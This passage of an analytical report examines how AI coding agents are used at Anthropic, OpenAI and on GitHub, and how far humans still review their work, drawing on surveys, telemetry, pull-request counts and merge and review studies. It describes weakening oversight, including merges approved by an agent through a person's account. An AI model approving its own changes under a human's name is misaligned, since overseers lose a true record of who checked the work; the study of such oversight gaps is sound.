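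The 0–20% answer is vague, partly because respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, estimated shares of their work in 20-point ranges. Someone who delegates almost nothing can therefore give the same answer as someone who delegates a fifth of the job. Anthropic also points out that people may have understood "fully delegate" differently. Some may have meant work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look.

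The sample probably leans towards people with strong views. About half of the respondents answered posts in internal Slack channels, and the other half came from 207 people whom Anthropic contacted directly. The survey wasn't anonymous, and employees may have wanted to make their company's product look good. If so, they would tend to overstate how much they can delegate, which makes the low figure more believable.

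The interviews help explain why people who use an agent heavily still fully delegate little of their work. Engineers said they tended to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, unimportant or boring, and to keep design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the organisation. If they chose a task because its result was easy to check, a few seconds of checking might have been enough, so little recorded supervision doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

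Some people's work had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it, and one estimated the shift at "70%+". Others spent more time on some tasks because they had to clean up Claude's code or understand code they hadn't written. Several worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them if Claude does the coding.

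### When Claude leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a research automation index that grades how much of the work AI does. It found that Claude led 26% of the work, with a human supervising, up from less than 1% in February.

This is a much larger change than any in the 2025 study, but a graded scale can exaggerate a gradual shift. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks, a small improvement could move all of them into the higher category within a few months. "Leading" a task also differs from completing it unaided, which is OpenAI's measure. If a researcher corrects the agent three times, Claude may still count as leading the work, but OpenAI would not count the task as completed unaided. The 26% therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46%.

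### Agent hours and employee hours

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) compared the hours that agents and employees work. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This figure excludes agents that run fully on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for Anthropic's research organisation.

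OpenAI uses a similar measure. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, while before June the agents' total had still been below the humans'. With an eight-hour day, the ratios work out as follows:

| Staff, August 2026 | Agent hours per human hour | Agent hours per person per workday |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research | 3.1 | About 25 |
| Anthropic, whole company | 6 | 48 |
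| Anthropic, research | 19 | 152 |

OpenAI has the equivalent of roughly one agent per researcher running day and night, while Anthropic's research organisation has more than six. A real sixfold difference between two such similar organisations would be surprising, especially as Anthropic's figure leaves out its fully autonomous agents.

The companies may count hours differently. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. If Anthropic's 19 hours included waiting, its agents would be active for only about four of them, which is close to OpenAI's figure. However, Anthropic describes these as hours worked, which suggests that it leaves waiting out.

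News reports also disagree about when agents at Anthropic overtook people. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) gives March. So does 华尔街见闻, which counts interactive and autonomous agents together. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), based on Guardian reporting, gives May. The later date may refer to interactive agents alone.

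Agent hours, like the length of a turn, are a poor guide to how much people delegate, because helper agents inflate the total if each one's time counts separately. OpenAI includes helper agents when it counts researchers who run four or more agents at once, so a researcher who gives one instruction to an agent that starts three helpers counts as running four.

Spending is also an unreliable measure of delegation. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI says the increase partly reflects more activity, but also more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave. Researchers almost certainly didn't delegate four times as much work in October as in August.

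### Reading time as a limit on supervision

In the employment study, Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

In a 40-hour week, that is 20 hours of reading. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for plain text, a person can read 288,000 words in that time. Anthropic's customers get about 2,400 words per turn from Claude Code, so 20 hours is enough to read 120 such turns, or 24 per working day. Three or four agents working in parallel can easily produce that much. Code also takes longer to read than plain text.

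The calculation shows how long it would take employees to read all of their agents' output, not how much they actually read. Output they don't read may still be supervised. Much of an agent's output is intermediate, such as search results and remarks about what it will do next, and a person can check a finished program by running it. But many employees can no longer routinely read everything, so they have to choose what to look at. The share they can read will shrink further as agent hours grow while the working week stays the same.

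Code review faces the same pressure. Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits per person in August 2026 as in December 2025, according to the Korean summary. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes and the time per commit stayed the same, reviewing would now take about 20 hours. Smaller commits or automated review would reduce the load. Otherwise, reviewers must work far longer or spend less time on each change. In an article on Anthropic's plans for automating AI development, The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company.

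Review can become a bottleneck even if people supervise no more than they used to. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from five hours to 1.4. Review still takes an hour, but its share of the total rises from 20% to 71%.

The 80% waiting time also needs careful interpretation. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. has waited 15 hours, mostly while its user was at home. The figure includes time when someone is reading the agent's work, as well as time when people are asleep, in a meeting or busy with another agent. One employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

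Better evidence of active supervision comes from what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which includes building tools to make agents' work visible and monitoring agents' progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny describes the same figure as the share of employees' time spent managing agents, which is a different claim, because someone could use a fifth of their Claude sessions for meta-work and still spend most of the day in meetings or reading.

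These are sessions with Claude, so people are partly using agents to supervise other agents. A dashboard that shows which of 20 agents is stuck lets a person supervise more agents than they could by reading each one's output. But they may miss a fault that the dashboard wasn't built to show.

The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company tripled in size over the year and hired more people for non-technical roles. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets this as people spending more time on coordination and decisions while agents do the repetitive coding. That fits the other findings, although fast-growing companies tend to hold more meetings whether or not they use AI.

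### What an employer can measure

The employment study draws on telemetry, personnel records, calendars, internal messages, surveys and 17 interviews, so it can follow the same employees over time. The published studies of Claude's customers mostly can't. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the average didn't rise only because productive newcomers joined.

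Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and the company deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. As they acknowledge, the comparison is weakened because engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone may start using an agent because a large project is about to begin, and would then have written more code anyway.

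The equal revert rate is mildly reassuring about quality, but people revert code only when they notice a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when they have five times as many commits to review. Some faults also take months to appear.

Employers can also see when staff ask their colleagues for less help. At OpenAI, researchers post less often in one of the main channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, one employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A colleague who helps with a broken experiment may also point out other mistakes in how it was set up. This informal supervision may be disappearing as people ask each other fewer questions, and logs of agent sessions would not show the loss.

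OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, and says that people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The text count is weak support for this, because a decision such as "Drop the second experiment" may save a month of work but takes far less text than the experiment's code. Counting who made each decision, as Anthropic has done for its customers, would be a better test.

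Both companies have a stake in the results. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's employment study, which came out shortly before an expected stock listing. It helps a company that sells agents if investors hear that those agents do six times as much work as its staff. Some of the findings are easier to believe because they are less flattering, such as the low share of fully delegated work in 2025 and OpenAI's 25% figure for serving code.

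*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI research is automated and the effects of that automation. One concern is whether human oversight can keep up as the research accelerates. Hours and completion rates mainly measure the acceleration. To measure oversight, the companies could record how much of the agents' output people open, how long they spend on it and how many planted errors they catch.

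### Why other workplaces may differ

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place to use agents. Much the same is true of Anthropic. Staff at both companies get new models early, and many work on AI itself, so learning to use an agent is close to their job.

Workplace culture also affects how much people delegate and how much they review. One Anthropic employee described constant pressure "to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything". Under such pressure, people may delegate tasks they would rather do themselves, or that an agent does no better. A hospital or bank that must account for every change to its software will probably require more review, even if it uses the same agents.

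OpenAI's researchers seem to depend heavily on their agents. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best ones. The choice was hypothetical, but few software teams elsewhere seem likely to give up that many colleagues.

Few other employers could afford to use agents this much. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI over 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay the list price. A customer would pay much closer to that price, and so would have good reason to consider which tasks are worth delegating.

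## Counts of pull requests written by agents

In October 2026, GitHub reported that more than 40% of the pull requests opened on its site in September had started as an agent's draft. Other counts from 2026 range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of this variation comes from counting different things, in different repositories, at different times. All the counts depend on agents leaving traces, because agents' code looks much like people's code.

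### Traces that give an agent away

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that dozens of agents leave on GitHub. Most of these traces fall into four groups.

| Trace | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, commits under its own name | Agents that work under the developer's name | Very little |
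| Branch name or label | A branch whose name starts with "codex/" | Branches that users rename | Commits that a person wrote by hand on the same branch |
| Co-author tag | A line in the commit message that names Claude | Tags that users switch off or that merging deletes | Commits in which the agent played only a small part |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which contain instructions for agents | People who keep the file off GitHub or don't have one | Projects where nobody uses the agent |

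Bot accounts are the most reliable trace of coding agents, but counting only those accounts can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and checked samples of the matches by hand. Every bot-account match they checked was correct. But by autumn 2025, Claude Code's own account had made only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits they could link to Claude Code. They found almost all the others through lines in the commit messages. The total is a minimum because it leaves out commits without any trace.

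Text in commit messages is a less reliable sign of an agent's work. In the samples that Khosravani and Mockus checked, 75% of matches were correct in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. The rate rose partly because they had corrected a search pattern. Searching for author names also picked up people called Claude.

A configuration file shows that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but not that anyone used one. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those also had commits with Claude's signature. The remaining projects may have stopped using the agent, never started, or used it without leaving a signature. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such files in 22,854 popular repositories, points out that a project can forbid co-author tags.

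The choice of trace also affects which agents researchers find. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can delete the agent's tag. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of agent pull requests. AIDev had 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but their search found only 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, AIDev had only 5,137 pull requests, while their search found 850,157 commits. The two datasets cover somewhat different periods, but the difference is far too small to explain these gaps. A researcher who counted only pull requests or only commits would therefore conclude that hardly anyone used one of these two agents.

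The kind of work that people seem to delegate also depends on whether pull requests or commits are counted. Khosravani and Mockus compared the two for Devin, which leaves traces in both. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

Amplifying's *Methodology*, which describes a public index of coding agents, lists 12 of its 34 agents as leaving no detectable public trace. Traces can also disappear. In the December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), weekly pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent have dropped by 99% in four weeks, to 170, and those from Google's agent Jules have dropped from about 27,000 in late October to nine. Amplifying calls the Copilot decline real because it counts that agent's bot activity exactly. But it's hard to believe that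 two rival products lost nearly all their users in the same month. A change in how the agents identify themselves seems much more likely, and Amplifying reports a similar case in November 2025, when an old Codex signal stopped working.

Nobody knows how much agent work goes undetected. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that the median commit without agent traces added 10 lines in established projects and 29 in projects less than about seven months old. They consider such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of the commits without traces in the newer projects. They may be right, but commits in new projects might be larger anyway because people write more code from scratch when starting a project. A comparison with new projects from 2023, before coding agents were common,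 would help settle this.

### GitHub's figures for 2026

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) is its annual report on site activity. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests first drafted by agents rose from 17% in March to above 40% in September. The September total was 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March figure. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the 40% figure. GitHub said that activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but didn't single out one cause.

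It would be easy to conclude that agents are replacing pull requests that people used to write. The totals don't support that:

| Pull requests opened | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | About 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | Over 40% |
| All pull requests | About 108 million | Under 275 million |
| No detected agent | About 90 million | Under 165 million |

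Dividing September's 110 million pull requests with a detected agent by six gives about 18 million for March, and dividing that by 0.17 gives a March total of about 108 million. About 90 million pull requests in March therefore had no detected agent. In September, the 110 million made up more than 40% of the total, so the total was less than 275 million and fewer than 165 million had no detected agent.

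The 165 million is an upper limit, so pull requests without a detected agent did not necessarily increase. They would have fallen below 90 million only if the agents' share had been higher than 55% (110 ÷ 200), and GitHub probably wouldn't describe a share that high as "more than 40%". Most likely, they increased too, and the agents' share rose because agents' pull requests increased much faster.

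Besides human work, these other pull requests include work by agents that GitHub didn't detect, and perhaps routine updates from older bots that keep a project's software libraries current. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub describes the agent use it detects as a minimum.

Some of the rise in the agents' share could come from better detection. Amplifying reports that Cursor signed almost none of its work before February 2026 and has since signed a great deal. If more agents began to identify themselves between March and September, the agents' share in GitHub's data would rise even if developers delegated no more than before. But better detection only reclassifies pull requests, so it can't explain why the total number of pull requests apparently more than doubled.

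The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of how much work people delegate, because one pull request can contain a corrected typo or a whole new feature. A developer who used to put a week's changes into one pull request may now let agents open five small ones. The 40% therefore doesn't measure the share of code that agents write or the share of developers who use them.

As a rough indication of size, GitHub reported that about 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. Rojas notes that this can mean more work for reviewers. However, the figures count the coupon fix in the first section, where the agent edited the cart code and added a test, the same way as a change to 300 files. If the comparison group includes routine bot updates, many of which change a single file, the gap between agents and people could also be smaller than eight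 points, or people could even change multiple files more often than agents.

### Why other trackers report lower shares

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) comes closest to GitHub's figure, with agent marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled through September 27. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across a million critical open-source repositories. The share was lower still in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which found declared AI involvement in 4.13% of commits to 5,682 important repositories in the first half of 2026.

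| Source | Period | What it counts | Repositories | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, as EconoTimes reports | September 2026 | Pull requests | Public and private | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Late September 2026 | Pull requests | Public, sampled | 32.5% |
| AI World | May 2026 | Pull requests | A million critical open-source ones | 10% |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | January to June 2026 | Commits | 5,682 critical open-source ones | 4.13% |

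The difference in dates explains part of the gap between AI World's and GitHub's figures. If GitHub's share had risen steadily from March to September, it would have been about 25% in May. Since activity only picked up around June, the May share was probably between 17% and 25%, still roughly twice AI World's 10%.

The rest of that gap probably comes from the choice of repositories and the way agents were detected. AI World selected projects that a great deal of other software depends on, and their maintainers have good reason to be careful about what they accept. It also looked for agents named as co-authors, which would miss much of Codex's work. Such choices can make a large difference even when the counts cover the same six months. The analyst firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of declared AI involvement in 15 large projects and found it in under 1% of commits. The 4.13% in *a year of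 ai disclosure in critical packages* comes from looking for four kinds in thousands of projects.

AI World's data also fit the arithmetic for GitHub. While the agents' share was rising, the number of pull requests that AI World classed as human-authored rose from around 300,000 to 400,000. It then fell for two months from March. AI World notes that code production dips every April, and some developers may have started letting their agents be listed as the authors.

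Amplifying and GitHub cover the same month, but Amplifying counts only pull requests in public repositories. In late October, it counted about 1.6 million a week with Claude Code's mark, and on October 31 that mark appeared on 19.8% of all public pull requests. Together these figures imply about 8 million public pull requests a week, or 35 million a month. GitHub counted 110 million that month from agents alone. Even if agents had opened every public pull request, about two thirds of those 110 million would have to be in private repositories. Amplifying warns that its larger counts can be off by 30 to 40 percent, but if the public total were 40% higher, more than half of the agent pull requests would still have to be private.

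GitHub's 40% is therefore mainly about private code. Outsiders can't check the figure, because the trackers cover only a small part of what GitHub counted. GitHub is in the best position to know and may well be right, but it also sells coding agents.

Amplifying's figures vary widely. Its sampled share fell from 32.5% in late September to 21% at the end of October and 17.8% in late November. For the whole of October, it reports that 30.1% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages had an agent mark. That count leaves out repositories without one of those languages, such as collections of documents, which may be why it is higher than the sampled share at the end of October.

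Each sample also covers very little time. It contains the 1,000 most recent public pull requests, and by late November people and programs were opening roughly 18 a second, judging by Amplifying's counts, so a sample covered about a minute. A single account that opens hundreds of pull requests in a burst could shift the result. The 17.8% comes from just two samples, but in a separate count for a full day, 17.5% of public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, which suggests that the 17.8% wasn't far off.

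Claude Code's share of public pull requests fell from 19.8% to 17.5% between late October and late November, while its weekly count rose from 1.6 million to 1.9 million. The total must therefore have grown by about a third in a month, so the fall in share doesn't mean that developers used agents less. Amplifying doesn't say what the additional pull requests were. They could have come from people, from automated accounts or from agents that leave no mark.

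### Counting projects that use agents

*Agentic Much?* estimates how many projects use agents. Robbes and colleagues selected 128,018 active GitHub projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They searched for traces of 63 agents and estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had used one by February 21, 2026. By the end of May, their estimate was 31.6% to 38.2%.

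False positives are unlikely to have affected these figures much. Two researchers checked about 400 pull requests that the search had flagged and found one clear error. About 2% of flagged commits were false positives, and no flagged files were, though a few were borderline.

The upper estimate allows for projects that hide their traces. In Robbes and colleagues' April 2026 run, 18,768 of 127,670 established projects had agent files or listed such files as ones to keep off GitHub. Another 15,015 had traces only in their commits or pull requests, bringing the total to 26.5%. Of the projects with file traces, 64.7% also had commit traces, so looking at commits alone would have missed about a third of them. If commits miss the same proportion of the projects without file traces, the 15,015 represent about 23,200 projects (15,015 ÷ 0.647), and the total rises to 32.9%.

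That correction is sensible but probably too small, because people who keep agent files out of a project may also be more likely to switch off co-author tags. If so, a search of commits would miss more than a third of the projects without file traces.

These percentages are shares of projects, not of pull requests, and a project counts as a user if it has any trace of an agent. If ten projects have 100 pull requests each, and three of them try an agent on five pull requests each, then 30% of the projects use agents, but agents wrote only 1.5% of the pull requests.

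Agent use is uneven across projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories, an average of about 11 each, and found intensive use in only a small subset. Projects with one to five contributors used agents more heavily, and a larger share of their contributors took part. Even among projects with at least one agent commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that agents made only 6.7% of commits in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots.

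Robbes and colleagues got a very different result when they applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025. They estimated that 72% to 76% of these used agents. The selection rules probably raise this figure, because a project less than about seven months old had to have 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code already, which is easier to achieve with an agent. Many of the projects are also tools for coding agents, whose developers are likely to use agents themselves. Still, using an agent now seems normal in new, fast-growing projects.

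### What authorship leaves open

Knowing who wrote the first draft of a pull request doesn't tell us how closely a person directed the agent beforehand or how carefully anyone reviewed the result. In the coupon example, the developer corrected the agent partway through and a colleague reviewed the change. GitHub would count this as one agent-started pull request, just as it would if the developer had typed "fix the coupons", left the agent alone and merged the result unread.

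Most pull requests on GitHub in September had no detected agent, and for the others, GitHub's count doesn't record whether the developer walked away or watched every step. The data therefore don't support Rojas's claim, in an article on GitHub's report, that typing a short instruction and walking away while a machine writes the code is "the default way software gets written" on GitHub. Rojas also says, with better support, that the 40% doesn't mean nearly half of all code goes without oversight.

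Pull requests without a detected agent are no better as evidence of human involvement. A developer can turn off an agent's tags, let it write everything, glance at the result and open the pull request under their own name. If that developer later turns the tags on and starts reading every line, the count of agent-written pull requests will rise even though the developer is supervising more closely.

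## What happens to agent pull requests after they are opened

A developer who lets an agent work with little supervision during a session can still check its work in the pull request. In public projects on GitHub, outsiders can see each pull request's comments, approvals and outcome. These records are good evidence of which account did what but much weaker evidence of whether anyone read the code.

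### The AIDev dataset

Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests attributed to five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the dataset with 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, that ends on August 1, 2025. This version also includes comments, review verdicts and a timeline of events for 33,596 of the pull requests, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

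Most studies of review use this smaller set or part of it, so when several agree, their findings often come from the same pull requests. Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests in the set. The data stop before most of the growth in agent use, so they show how people treated the weaker agents of early and mid-2025.

### How many projects merge, and how quickly

| Sample | Pull requests | Merged |
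|---|---|---|
| Agents, over 100 stars, closed | 29,585 | About 76% |
| Agents, at least 500 stars, closed | 11,048 | 61% |
| Copilot only, closed after an outside review or comment | 2,194 | 68% |
| Infrastructure code, disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% |
| Infrastructure code, "silent" agent | 27,842 | 87.4% |
| Infrastructure code, human | 199,343 | 78.9% |

The top row is derived from figures in Chung and Hassan's *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), and the next two come from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026). All three papers use the AIDev dataset, but their rates differ by up to 15 percentage points because they include different pull requests. Codex accounts for 70% of the pull requests in the top row's sample, but a much smaller share in the sample limited to repositories with at least 500 stars. Requiring an outside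 comment excludes pull requests that people merged without commenting.

In the infrastructure figures from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), the merge rate for silent agents' pull requests ranged from 4 points below the human rate to 8.5 points above it, depending on the comparison. The rate for disclosed agents was lower than the human rate in every comparison, by 2.6 to 10.4 points. The lower rate for disclosed agents agrees with earlier work, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which found that popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's.

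A lower acceptance rate suggests that someone is choosing which pull requests to merge, but it doesn't show how carefully. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections. It also cites better evidence of checking. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged most Claude Code pull requests, but that a person had revised nearly half of those before they were merged.

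Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the smaller AIDev set were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.9% of the people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

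Two minutes is enough to read a small change but not a large one. The time is also measured from when the pull request opens, which leaves out any earlier review. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request comes from the developer's own account, and the developer may already have spent half an hour reading the change and discarded worse attempts that never became pull requests.

### Who leaves a review

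*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified the review activity on all 33,596 pull requests. It also compared agents' pull requests with people's in repositories that had both.

| Recorded review | Agents, all repositories (33,596) | Agents, shared repositories (9,616) | People, shared repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
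| Only by AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any visible human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Much of the apparent difference between human participation in agents' pull requests and in people's comes from differences between projects. Overall, no person left a visible trace on 84% of agents' pull requests (first column). But in the shared repositories, people took part in agents' pull requests almost exactly as often as in each other's. Overall participation is low because of the remaining repositories, where people took part in only about 10% of agents' pull requests, a figure calculated by subtraction.

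The content of people's comments did differ. In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A person may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only seeing that a test failed.

Duma and colleagues' method undercounts human review in some cases and overcounts it in others. They treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so a silent approval doesn't count. They also seem to have used only general discussion comments, because their total of 39,122 exactly matches the number AIDev lists for that type. If so, a colleague who left ten inline comments on the code and an approval could be missing from the human share, because AIDev stores inline comments and review verdicts separately. However, a comment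 with nothing but "thanks" counts as human participation.

The records also don't show whether the reviewer was a second person. The studies don't directly count how often the developer who launched an agent also merged its work. The closest figure comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 repositories. In the average project, the pull request's author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests and 21.5% of merged human ones. Another person took part in about 25% of the merged agent pull requests and 48% of the human ones.

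Agarwal and colleagues point out that the interpretation of this result depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If it is the author, the developer who launched it is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common than for human code. If it is a tool, the same developer is checking their own work, and independent review has roughly halved. The second interpretation seems more accurate when the purpose of review is to catch mistakes, because a developer who misunderstood the problem will write a wrong instruction and then approve code that follows it.

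### Whether review is fading

Agarwal and colleagues also found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. The median time to merge agent pull requests rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while for people's pull requests it rose from about five hours to eight.

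This is the strongest evidence that people began to check agents' work more at this stage, but "human review" here includes comments from the developer who launched the agent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the change to more pull requests getting some review, and much less to more people joining in. A shift in the mix of agents may also contribute. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex pull requests were merged without a recorded review phase, so a fall in Codex's share of the sample would lower the no-review rate even if nobody changed their habits.

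*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), however, reports that individual reviewers approve more of agents' pull requests over time and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approval of agents' pull requests still rose with reviewers' experience after accounting for the date, and that approval of pull requests written by people showed no similar trend over the same months.

Reviewers may be getting careless, or they may have learned which agent mistakes to look for and stopped commenting on the rest. Their colleagues may also be giving agents better instructions.

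These findings don't contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a project can start reviewing pull requests it used to ignore while its regular reviewers say less about each one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studies open-source projects for AI research with a stricter measure, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a person other than the author. That share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Human comments per thousand changed lines have roughly halved since early 2024, but that rate also falls when changes get bigger and reviewers write the same number of comments.

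*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) offers contrary evidence, citing an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer attention or worse code, but people took part in them either way.

### Bots as reviewers

In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, AI agents were the only recorded reviewers of 41% of pull requests opened by agents and 35% of those opened by people. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

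*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 agent pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by bots and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the lower rate to the bots' noisy comments. It rated most of the closed pull requests it examined from the bot-reviewed group as containing little useful feedback.

The comparison can't establish that the bots caused the lower rate. If no maintainer is interested in a change, none will comment on it, so the bot is its only reviewer and the change is abandoned. The higher abandonment rate among bot-only pull requests (34.9% compared with 21.6%) fits that explanation just as well.

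### What a merge or a missing comment proves

Nearly all merges are made from a person's account. Chung and Hassan found that automated accounts made only 54 merges (0.24%), and a person had completed a review before 33 of those. They conclude that people still hold almost all merge authority.

That is accurate as a description of accounts, but it is little evidence of attention, because someone or something has to merge every accepted change, including those that nobody read. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a 30-second "looks good to me" from a thorough review. Their finding that 90.3% of Copilot pull requests entered a review phase is also weak evidence of attention, because a request for review is enough to count.

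An approval from a person's account may not mean that the person clicked the button. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, compared GitHub's records with saved agent sessions at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. During two weeks in October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those from a dependency bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but GitHub recorded both the same way.

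A missing comment is just as ambiguous. A reviewer who reads 80 lines, finds nothing wrong and merges the change leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. Comments tend to appear when something needs fixing or explaining, so better code should attract fewer of them even from equally careful readers. Developers may also have reviewed some of the code before the pull request was opened. In the coupon example from the first section, the developer made the most important correction during the session, and GitHub has no record of it.

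### Follow-up fixes

If fewer people check agents' changes properly, more faults should surface after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for such faults by following 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev and 5,044 merged human ones from the same repositories, all of which had at least 500 stars.

For each merge, the researchers looked for a later pull request that was merged into the same project within 30 days, was labelled as a fix in AIDev, and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring boilerplate. They found a candidate for 22.9% of the agent merges that they could observe for the full 30 days. Two changes to the same file may be unrelated, so they also checked whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Only 4.5% of agent merges had a fix that passed this check. Two of the researchers labelled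 50 pairs by hand, and a Claude model judged the rest. One researcher rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had confirmed were real.

The comparison with people uses a shorter period that both groups share, and so fewer merges:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a verified fix within 30 days | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), or about 13 more fixes per thousand merges. The result is based on 169 merges that needed fixing, and the true difference could be small. They didn't adjust this figure for the size or type of change, so agents may have had more error-prone jobs.

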